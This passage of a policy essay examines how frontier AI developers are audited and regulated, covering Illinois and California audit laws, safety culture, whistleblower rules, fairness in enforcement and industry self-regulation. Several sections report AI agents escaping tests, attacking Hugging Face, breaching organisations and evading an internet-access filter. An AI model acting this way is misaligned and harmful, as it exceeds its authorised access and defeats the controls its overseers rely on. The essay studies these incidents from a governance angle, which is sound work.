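It is too early to say what the programmes have achieved. Transluce's six weeks start in early December, so its report is unlikely to appear before 2027.

### Audits in Illinois, auditors in California

From 2028, Illinois will replace some of this goodwill with a legal duty. A large developer will have to hire an auditor every year and provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises or make no copies. The auditor must be competent in frontier AI safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on its findings. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

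METR points out that the audit covers only procedure, but a similar audit could have settled the dispute over GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders could not tell from the system card whether OpenAI ever assigned the risk tiers that its framework promised, but an auditor with access to the company's records could have found out. Even if OpenAI had assigned the tiers too leniently, it could have passed the audit as long as it had followed its own procedure.

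The rule on fees prevents a developer from paying extra for a good result, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can apparently choose a different one the next year. Plants in Gujarat also chose their auditors, which gave auditors a reason to become known for leniency.

California has begun to regulate auditors instead. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a developer to have an audit, according to a commentary on Mondaq, although CBS News headlined its story *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

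AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI company's compliance with state law to register from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the developer within the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of auditors with state credentials, called independent verification organisations.

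SB 813 gives developers a reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, having had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court might treat the audit as a sign of care. This could encourage good audits, but it could also lead developers to choose auditors who find little. Judges could also come to accept audits as uncritically as they accepted employers' anti-discrimination policies.

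Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The state now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations. Mondaq gives two deadlines for opening the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027.

Newsom also told the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend, by 16 November, whether to place verification organisations inside frontier developers to check their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The recommendations were also to cover a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models and wider incident reporting that would include losses of control. If California made embedded verification compulsory, developers could no longer withdraw access at will, as Anthropic and OpenAI still can.

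### A proposal for deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much outsiders can trust the results. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from the best of current practice to an audit thorough enough to rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second, as a near-term goal, for the leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have both experience of auditing and an interest in its growth.

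At the second level, auditors would rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. The paper calls for access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's purpose. METR's access at Anthropic seems fairly close to this, except that it excludes model design, while OpenAI's assessors each see a narrower part of the company. An auditor in Illinois will be entitled to what it needs to check procedure, which may be much less than it would need to judge whether a model is dangerous.

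Yearly audits may also be too infrequent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and to treat the findings as expired when those conditions change. OpenAI released major models in July, September and November 2026, so a yearly report could describe models that most customers had already stopped using.

To keep auditors independent, the paper recommends public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors' pay less dependent on the companies they audit. Illinois and California have adopted parts of this, but neither has adopted central payment or assignment of auditors, which were the main features of the Gujarat reform.

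The paper also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board Congress created in 2002 to inspect the auditors of American listed companies. If that body regularly repeated a sample of each auditor's work, this would come close to a system of back-checks. California will be able to investigate an alleged violation and strike an auditor off its register, but somebody first has to notice that an audit was bad. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors filed false reports even though the regulator could take away their certificates for it.

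## Firm culture and what happens inside the company

A developer's own staff decide whether to run a test or hold back a model, regardless of who audits the company. The manager who decides on a release bears only a small part of the company's costs, whereas the deterrence condition treats the company as a single decision-maker that weighs all of them.

Suppose that delaying a model to finish a promised test would cost a company $50 million, and that skipping the test carries an expected fine of $120 million. The company does better by delaying, but the manager in charge of the launch loses a $200,000 bonus if the date slips. Skipping the test gives the manager a 10% chance of being caught and losing $1 million in pay and prospects, an expected loss of $100,000. The manager therefore does better by launching on time. A larger fine on the company doesn't change the manager's incentive unless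 the company passes some of it on to the manager.

### From a legal duty to a decision

A company can close this gap by making a named person responsible for compliance, letting someone outside the product team delay a release, and rewarding safety staff for accurate estimates of risk. If only the legal department deals with the rule, engineers may see it only as a form to complete before launch. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its internal governance but does not specify who must be able to stop a release.

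Warnings also have to reach the people who can act on them. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger, advised against launching in cold weather. Their managers withdrew the advice after NASA officials challenged it. The shuttle broke up after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision had not known of the engineers' original advice.

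A lawsuit against xAI alleges a failure at a similar level, in which a manager one level down ignored a commitment made at the top of the company. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now leads the non-profit Center for AI Safety, says that Elon Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those directives (The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*). The complaint says Ba misrepresented figures to avoid an audit required by European rules and would "rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one", until Musk had to intervene (Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*). Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present his safety findings to the company's leaders. The claims are unproven, and xAI had not commented when the two outlets reported the suit.

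No framework can settle every decision about risk in advance. Safety culture means the habits a firm's staff share for handling the decisions that rules and inspectors leave open.

### Pulp mills under similar rules

In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, the best-known study of management attitudes and compliance, Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003) looked at 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, Washington State and Georgia. In interviews, they asked managers at each mill how they had handled particular problems. They then sorted the mills into five types, from "environmental laggards" to "true believers", according to how actively managers looked for environmental information, responded to it and built it into daily routines.

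The mills generally complied with their permits, and most did much better than required. At nine North American mills, discharges of organic pollution averaged 38% of the legal limit. The three cleanest mills discharged 23% as much as the three dirtiest, and differences in mill size did not explain the gap.

The country or state a mill was in mostly didn't explain its performance either. American regulators had a reputation for strict rules and heavy penalties, yet American mills were as likely to be in the worse half as in the better half. Kagan and colleagues concluded that regulation had produced large improvements everywhere, while management style and pressure from communities and activists helped explain why some mills went further. But the study had so few mills in each place that it could have missed a moderate effect of national enforcement.

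Mills whose parent companies had been more profitable in the early 1990s also tended to have more ambitious environmental management at the end of the decade, with a correlation of 0.62. A rich company can afford both a committed environmental manager and better equipment, so some of what looks like culture may be wealth. Outside pressure could also explain some of it. In separate work on companies' "social licence", Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton found that the demands of communities and activists can be tougher than the law, although companies can't accept measures that are too unprofitable.

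The most important point for AI is that regulation came first. It forced the mills to install expensive treatment systems, and attitudes then explained some of the remaining differences. Frontier developers have no comparable minimum standard, so safety would depend much more on good management.

### Compliance systems and promises of self-policing

Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law. In *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), they compared formal measures, such as compliance manuals, training and dedicated staff, with how companies said they managed compliance in practice. Formal systems made a small difference. Managers' commitment to compliance, their oversight and planning, and the resources they had were just as important.

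An AI developer that appoints a safety officer to satisfy a regulator should therefore expect only a modest benefit unless senior managers support the officer. But the survey relied on companies' own reports of their commitment and practice. A respondent who wanted the company to look good could have exaggerated both, making them seem more closely related than they were.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel relied less on companies' accounts of themselves. For *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), they tracked American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these plants had promised to police themselves under a federal programme that reduced penalties for companies that disclosed their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which plants then improved.

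Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it. The plants were not randomly assigned to any of these conditions, so those that promised without a threat may already have been better managed. Close surveillance could also have improved conduct with or without a promise.

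Leading AI developers wrote their first frameworks without a legal threat, which on this evidence is a good sign. But they lack the other favourable condition, because SB 53 provides for no inspections. The result for poor compliers also suggests that self-policing works least well at the firms that most need to change.

### Peer review in the American nuclear industry

An industry can also put pressure on its own members. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year. INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), INPO kept the plants' grades confidential, but the utilities' chief executives saw one another's grades at an annual meeting, where anyone with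 a bad grade had to face colleagues who understood what it meant.

Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, probably contributed to the decline, but its effect is hard to measure. Every plant belonged to it, so there is no comparison group, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period.

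Rees's title refers to how an accident at one plant could ruin them all. This was partly because the Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner to contribute to compensation after a serious accident at anyone's plant. But when INPO began, the maximum contribution was only $5 million per reactor, and Congress did not raise it to $63 million until 1988. The utilities probably worried more that a second accident would turn the public and the government against nuclear power altogether.

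The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO also depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much result. In 1987 the regulator shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote a harsh assessment of the company's management, and the two top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have started working once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

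AI developers might share the nuclear industry's fear that a catastrophe at one company could bring severe restrictions on all. But they have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson fund, and no American regulator licenses them. They are also direct competitors, whereas most nuclear utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies that could tell each other about their mistakes without losing customers.

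### Measuring culture separately from its results

After an accident, investigators often find a poor safety culture and then cite it as the cause. This reasoning is circular if the accident is the main evidence that the culture was poor. A company with the same habits and better luck would not have been judged this way. Staff surveys avoid this problem, but employees may give the answers their managers want.

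The pulp-mill researchers reduced the problem by agreeing on how to assess management before they analysed the pollution data. But they had chosen three of the mills for their excellent reputations and two for their average or poor ones, so they already had some idea of how those mills performed.

Researchers can also measure safety culture first and track safety performance afterward. Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes used a survey of 2,876 workers at 63 plants in *Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (2014). Plants where workers' answers indicated a stronger safety culture tended to have better safety records that year and, on some measures, the next year. The survey answers were still self-reports, but the safety records came from other sources.

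Records of what staff did are better evidence still. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, 2020) uses data from a company that runs internal reporting hotlines. Firms whose staff made more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. A busy hotline may therefore mean that employees trust it, not that the firm has more to hide. But well-run firms might have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits for other reasons.

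An auditor at an AI developer could collect similar records, such as how often safety objections delayed a release, who overruled the objections that didn't, and how long a warning took to reach someone who could act on it. The auditor could also send a test warning through the internal channel and time the response, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings without notice.

### Duties on culture and protection for whistleblowers

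Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to giving the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, computing power and information. They also commit to letting employees challenge risk decisions, keeping risk staff independent and giving them incentives to estimate risk correctly, according to METR. These measures are sensible answers to the manager's bonus problem, but the Code offers them mostly as examples of a healthy culture. A company could formally adopt all of them without changing how it promotes people.

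SB 53 relies more on individual employees. It requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic danger or violations of the law. The company must update an employee who files a report every month. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. If the process works, middle managers can't keep warnings from the board.

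An employee may also report to the Attorney General or a federal authority. If a retaliation dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

SB 53 is less clear about who gets this protection. Any employee in California can report a violation of the law, but only "covered employees", who are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that "covered employees" could mean everyone who works on information security or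 only a small safety team. The law does not cover contractors, who often do safety testing.

Suppose an engineer who maintains a company's servers notices that AI agents have escaped from a test but have not yet harmed anyone. The escape may not be a reportable incident, so the company may have broken no law by keeping quiet. SB 53 may not protect the engineer unless they count as a covered employee and reasonably believe that the escape reveals a catastrophic danger. The person best placed to notice the problem would therefore take a real risk by reporting it to the state.

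The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, though an employee who sues can also win damages. The institute adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a report reveals a danger but no violation.

No report or retaliation suit under SB 53's whistleblower provisions appears to be public as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence that nobody has used them, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly totals are not due until 2027. Kim's suit cannot test the new provisions, since xAI fired him before they took effect.

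New York's Attorney General has also invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. A federal whistleblower bill would protect contractors as well as employees, but it was still pending in November (The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026)).

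### Staff who objected in public

Employees of AI companies have often gone to the public instead of a regulator. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The company backed down after press coverage. He and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter asking for a right to warn about AI (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026).

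In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected her, because the dangers she raised were not the catastrophic kind it covers.

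In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was quitting the industry and criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI for pushing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, publicly called him "correct". Lawmakers from both parties, including some who rarely join such debates, responded by calling for new rules (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026)). Current and former OpenAI employees have also warned of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, in a statement quoted by the California Attorney General's office.

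Public dissent is ambiguous evidence about a company's culture. Coxon's resignation suggests that he saw no adequate remedy inside the company, while Hubinger's comment suggests that an Anthropic scientist felt able to criticise his employer openly. Silence is ambiguous too, because a company whose staff don't criticise it publicly may be safer, or its staff may be more afraid to speak.

Staff have some power because developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear losing staff who conclude their employer is doing harm. Within days of Coxon's criticism, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. His criticism may have influenced the timing, but the company was also responding to a summer of incidents and political pressure.

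### California's allegation about OpenAI's culture

In its November lawsuit, California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The California Attorney General's office says OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

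OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the other major labs face the same problem and pointed to improvements since the attack. These include a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals, according to the Associated Press.

Neither side's public argument settles what the firm's culture was like before the attack. The state infers the culture largely from the attack itself, and OpenAI's improvements came afterward. Messages from before July would be much better evidence, particularly if they showed that an employee noticed an escape and a manager decided to carry on. The lawsuit may make such messages public.

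### The pauses of 2026

After the attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement-learning training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. It then stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

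In September, OpenAI paused again, stopping a training run after the agent being trained evaded a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). For its most capable models, it then paused all other training, testing and use that involved tools. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

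The companies lost time in a close race through these pauses, which no American safety law appears to have required. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had weakened its written promise to pause, so its conduct in August was more cautious than its policy required. This supports culture as an explanation. But a company that cared only about money might also have paused. After a public attack, another escape would have been far more damaging and regulators were much more likely to notice it, which raised both the other losses and the chance of discovery in the deterrence condition.

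The August pauses are therefore poor evidence for either explanation. The September decisions are somewhat better evidence of a change inside OpenAI. Contacting a chatbot did far less damage than attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests before any release. Someone evidently had the power to stop a launch and used it. Still, California had been investigating OpenAI since August, and the company could expect any further mistake to appear in a lawsuit.

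Fear of liability and a better culture can also work together. A threat of legal action may give cautious employees an argument that their managers will accept, and a rule that starts as a legal precaution can become a habit. If fear was the main reason for OpenAI's delays, they should become rarer when the lawsuit ends and public attention moves on. If habits have changed, OpenAI should still delay models over problems that outsiders would probably never discover.

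OpenAI's change of position on regulation is ambiguous in the same way. After the attack, the company asked California to tighten a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It may have learned from the attack that the law was too weak. It may also have wanted its competitors to bear the cost of precautions that it now had to take anyway.

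## Legitimacy, fairness and what rivals do

Companies sometimes obey rules they could break without being punished. Their managers may agree with the rule, for instance because they also fear a model could help someone build a weapon. They may dislike the rule but think the authority behind it treats companies fairly and has a right to decide. Or they may comply because their competitors do, so they lose no business by obeying.

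A company's motive matters because each of these motives can fail in its own way. A company that agrees with a rule may stop complying if it changes its mind about the danger. A company that respects the regulator could stop cooperating if officials treat it badly. A company that only wants to keep level with its competitors will stop complying when they do.

### Tyler's account of fair procedure

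The best-known account of why fairness matters is the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which draws on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents. Tyler argued that people judge the police and courts more by how they reach a decision than by whether it favors them. Fair procedures build legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to obedience. People who hold this belief tend to obey even when nobody is likely to catch them.

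Procedural fairness is the perception that an authority makes and applies its rules with a hearing, consistency and respect. Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, list six things that shape this perception in Tyler's theory:

- voice, or the chance to tell one's side and have the authority consider it
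- consistency across people and over time
- impartiality, so that decisions depend on facts
- accuracy, through objective and open use of the best information
- correctability, or the chance to appeal to someone else
- respect for the person as a member of the community

Tyler's *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* groups the main elements of procedural justice into fair decision-making, which covers voice and neutrality, and fair personal treatment, which covers trust and respect.

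OpenAI complains that California's lawsuit targets it alone, which is an objection about consistency. If OpenAI's managers believe this, Tyler's theory predicts that they will cooperate less readily with the state in future, even if the suit is justified.

A company can also respect a regulator and still think the law is wrong. Murphy, Tyler and Curtis, in *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, point out that earlier research had studied the legitimacy of authorities but not of the laws they enforce. Using surveys on tax, social security and policing, they found that fair treatment mattered more to compliance among people who questioned the law than among those who accepted it. If that holds for companies, California has the most to gain from treating companies that oppose SB 53 fairly.

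### Danish farmers and Australian nursing homes

In *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Winter and May (2001) examined why Danish farmers followed environmental rules. They found that farmers' sense of duty and concern for what others thought of them had as much influence as their calculations of cost. Awareness of the rules was also critical, though that finding probably matters less for large AI developers, which have lawyers to read the rules.

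Winter and May also found that a formal inspection style could help up to a point, while coercion could backfire. In a related study of how Danish municipalities enforced these rules, May and Winter found that the inspectors' style mattered less than the municipality's choices. Municipalities got better compliance by inspecting more often, concentrating on the most important items and enlisting third parties. A friendly manner is therefore a poor substitute for regular inspections. But inspectors were not assigned to farmers at random in either study. An inspector may threaten a farmer who is already resisting, which would make threats look more harmful than they are.

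The most relevant test of procedural fairness is a study of Australian nursing homes, because it measured what organisations did. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, used government inspections of 410 homes. Inspectors rated each home on 31 standards, in areas such as health care, privacy and safety, and returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The researchers then asked the homes' directors how fairly the inspectors had treated them, and tested whether homes improved more when their directors reported fairer treatment.

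Overall, the homes had not improved by a measurable amount. In the main analysis, which covered 192 homes, each extra point on a ten-point fairness scale was associated with meeting 0.15 more of the 31 standards (standard error 0.20). Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would correspond to meeting only 1.5 more. The estimate is imprecise and is consistent with a benefit of about five standards or a small harm.

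One element of fairness, directors' sense that they had some control over the process, was associated with significantly better compliance. Makkai and Braithwaite doubt that these directors simply talked inspectors into higher ratings, because independent inspectors who re-rated 50 homes agreed very closely with the original ratings. However, the researchers asked about control after the second inspection, so a good result may have made directors feel that inspectors had listened to them.

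Praise from inspectors was more clearly associated with improvement. Each extra point on the praise scale was associated with meeting 0.62 more standards, or about 1.5 more for a rise of one standard deviation (2.43 points). The directors' fear of sanctions made no significant difference.

Fairness was much more closely related to what directors thought of the inspection programme. Its correlation with their satisfaction was 0.54, compared with 0.15 for the home's latest rating. A regulator that treats companies fairly could therefore hear that they are happy with the system and wrongly conclude that they are complying better.

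In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), which used data from the same inspections, Braithwaite and Makkai found that homes improved after managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. They recommend starting with dialogue and trust, and turning to punishment if a firm abuses that trust. However, inspectors were less trusting of homes at risk of slipping into poor care, so some of the apparent benefit of trust may reflect existing differences between the homes that were trusted and those that were not.

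### Whether fair treatment causes compliance

Studies of the police and courts have the same difficulty establishing cause and effect. People who think the police treat them fairly usually see the police as more legitimate, and those who do usually report obeying the law more. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, accept these associations but argue that nobody has shown them to be causal. Researchers would have to find a policy that made treatment fairer, then show that it changed people's view of the authority and that this change led them to obey more.

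Tyler replied to an earlier version of this argument in 2017, pointing to experiments and other causal studies from different fields that he thought strong enough to justify going ahead with police reform. Nagin and Telep answer that they are not merely asking for a randomised trial. In their view, people form their opinion of the law over a lifetime, through family, community and history, so a few polite encounters are unlikely to change it much.

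Experiments on single encounters have given mixed results. Rorie and colleagues count a randomised trial of traffic stops in Queensland among the evidence for Tyler's theory. But Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford found no such benefit in a similar trial in Scotland, reported in 2015.

Nagin and Telep are especially sceptical that fair policing reduces crimes such as robbery and assault, because laws against these acts remain legitimate however the police behave. A duty to file a quarterly risk summary lacks that moral standing. Fair treatment might therefore matter more for AI rules than for robbery, particularly since companies have so little history with the offices that enforce those rules, but nobody appears to have tested this.

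### From individuals to corporations

A company's conduct depends on many people, few of whom meet the regulator. Its lawyers may feel that the Attorney General's staff gave them a fair hearing, but the manager who decides on a release wasn't at the meeting. Goodwill toward the regulator can also be lost when the person who feels it leaves the company. Of the 341 nursing homes that inspectors visited twice, 103 had a new director by the second visit.

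The nursing-home directors ran small organisations, so their views could influence conduct quite directly. Rorie and colleagues studied a wider range of businesses. Their online survey reached 717 people in the United States whose work involved environmental management, a response rate of about 12%. Each respondent read short scenarios in which a manager broke an environmental rule or went beyond what the law required, and estimated the chance that they would do the same. The researchers analysed 1,465 of these responses.

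Views on fairness and legitimacy made little difference to what respondents said they would do. Those who thought people should obey a law even when they believe it is wrong were less willing to ignore an agency's compliance order, but no less willing to release a toxic substance into a waterway or mislabel hazardous waste. Rorie and colleagues conclude that legitimacy matters when managers deal directly with a regulator. The survey is a weak test of Tyler's theory, though, because most of its questions were about whether respondents valued fair treatment, not whether a regulator had treated them fairly. People may also act differently at work than they say they would in a scenario.

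For AI, this would make direct contact with officials important. OpenAI might comply promptly with a specific order from an official it respects, but take no extra care over a test that no official asks about. SB 53 involves little direct contact, since companies mainly publish documents and send in reports.

A resentful organisation can also do more damage than a resentful person. Makkai and Braithwaite quote the director of an American nursing-home association, who said that homes recover the cost of fines they resent by spending less on food. An AI developer that resented a penalty could similarly cover it by cutting its safety team's budget.

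### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining trust with force through an enforcement pyramid, with the mildest and most common response at the bottom and the harshest and rarest at the top. In a typical version, a regulator starts by persuading the firm. If that fails, it issues a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm corrects the problem, the regulator returns to milder responses.

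Suppose a developer's framework promises to delay any model whose risk is "unacceptable", without defining the word. An official first asks for a definition. If the company left it out by mistake, it can supply one and has no reason to resent the request. If the company left it out to keep its options open, it knows that refusing will lead to a formal order, then a fine, and eventually a restriction on the model, so complying with the first request is its best option too.

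Persuasion works on the second company only because the regulator can escalate to harsher sanctions. Otherwise, the company could discuss definitions for years. Sanctions between persuasion and a ban make the threat believable, since nobody would expect a regulator whose only sanction was a ban to shut down a widely used model over one vague word.

Other research gives the idea some support. Parker and Nielsen studied how Australian businesses saw the country's competition regulator. Fear of it had some influence on how firms managed compliance, but firms that saw it as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes. Only a minority saw it that way, which suggests the combination is hard to achieve. Peter May's *Regulation and Compliance Motivations* found that traditional regulation worked better than a voluntary approach alone, and that both fear of penalties and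 a sense of duty motivated firms.

One result from the nursing homes fits poorly with the pyramid. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), also by Braithwaite and Makkai, used interviews with 410 chief executives. Those who thought detection more certain complied somewhat better on some measures, but the perceived certainty and severity of sanctions made no difference. However, the Australian government could cut off funding to any of these homes, and the study only compared how seriously executives took that threat. It couldn't show how they would have behaved without the threat, or whether the top of the pyramid is necessary.

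California has very few enforcement steps for frontier AI between a polite request and a lawsuit. The European Commission has more, so an informal request from its AI Office should have more influence on firms.

### When compliance depends on rivals

Many of the costs of a safety rule depend on what competitors do. If every developer spends an extra month on testing, none of them falls behind. If only one does, it may lose customers to the rest. In a simple model, a firm complies when

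b ≥ c + d(1 − s)

where b is the benefit of complying, including any penalty the firm avoids, c is the direct cost, d is what the firm would lose by complying alone, and s is the share of its rivals that comply.

With b = 6, c = 4 and d = 5, the firm complies when at least 60% of its rivals do.

| Share of rivals complying | Total cost of complying | Benefit minus cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
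| 0% | 9 | −3 | Refuse |
| 40% | 7 | −1 | Refuse |
| 60% | 6 | 0 | Comply |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | Comply |
| 100% | 4 | 2 | Comply |

It is stable for every firm to comply and also for every firm to refuse, because in either case no firm gains by being the first to switch. The same firms could end up in either situation, depending on what they expect one another to do.

In a small industry, one or two refusals can determine whether the other firms comply. Suppose five developers all comply. If one drops out, each of the others still sees three of its four rivals complying, or 75%, and continues to comply. If a second drops out, the remaining three each see only two of four rivals complying, or 50%, and stop as well.

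A penalty can move firms from refusal to compliance. An expected penalty of 3 would raise b to 9, enough for a firm to comply alone. Once all of them complied, the original benefit of 6 would be enough to keep them complying. Punishing one firm can also reassure the others. Rorie and colleagues cite research in which sanctions restored companies' confidence that competitors would not gain by cheating. This works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing. Audits and transparency reports can help with that even if customers don't read them.

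The loss from acting alone, d, varies greatly between duties. For publishing a framework, d might be only 1, so the total cost would never exceed 5 and a firm would publish regardless of what its rivals did. For pausing a training run, d might be 20, so a firm would pause only if at least 90% of its rivals did too. This difference could explain why frameworks became fuller in 2026 while several companies weakened their promises to pause.

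The model treats all rivals alike, although a developer presumably worries most about whoever is closest to overtaking it. It also assumes that a developer is at a disadvantage if it complies and its rivals don't. But a developer that sells to banks might gain from being the only one with a serious outside audit, and lose that advantage once its rivals got audits too.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

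Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also warned that it would hold back frontier AI in Europe and harm European companies that wanted to build on it. His claim that the Code went beyond the Act is an objection to the Code's legitimacy, since it would mean that the drafters had gone further than the legislature.

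Two weeks later, xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions "over-reach". xAI therefore has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, although Google publicly warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. A signature therefore doesn't prove that a company agrees with the rules. The European Commission had encouraged companies to sign by promising signatories a more predictable path to compliance and warning that others might receive more requests for information.

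Meta can't have refused for fear of complying alone, because its main American competitors were signing at least the safety chapter. In the model, a firm that refuses while most rivals comply must find compliance itself more burdensome or less beneficial than they do. Meta may well have found it more burdensome, because at the time it let users download its leading models, which makes it harder to track how people use them or to withdraw a model later. It may also have sincerely believed that parts of the Code were unlawful. Either explanation predicts the refusal, so the refusal alone doesn't show which is right.

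Meta's decision also counts against a simple version of Tyler's theory. More than a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting the Code, and developers could comment on several drafts. Having a say in the drafting was evidently not enough to persuade Meta to accept the Code, though it may have helped persuade others.

xAI's choice is easier to read because the company separated the chapters. It accepted the part on catastrophic risk and rejected the parts on documentation and copyright, and five months later it sued California over the disclosure of training data. That is consistent with a principled belief that governments should regulate safety and little else. It is also what one would expect of a company whose training data is commercially sensitive. The safety chapter cost it little at first, because the AI Office couldn't enforce the rules for another year.

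### Support for SB 53 and the charge of self-interest

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. The company said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too fast to wait for one. It also argued that, without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, an argument that closely matches the rivals model.

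A month later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using fear to obtain rules that would favour it over smaller companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

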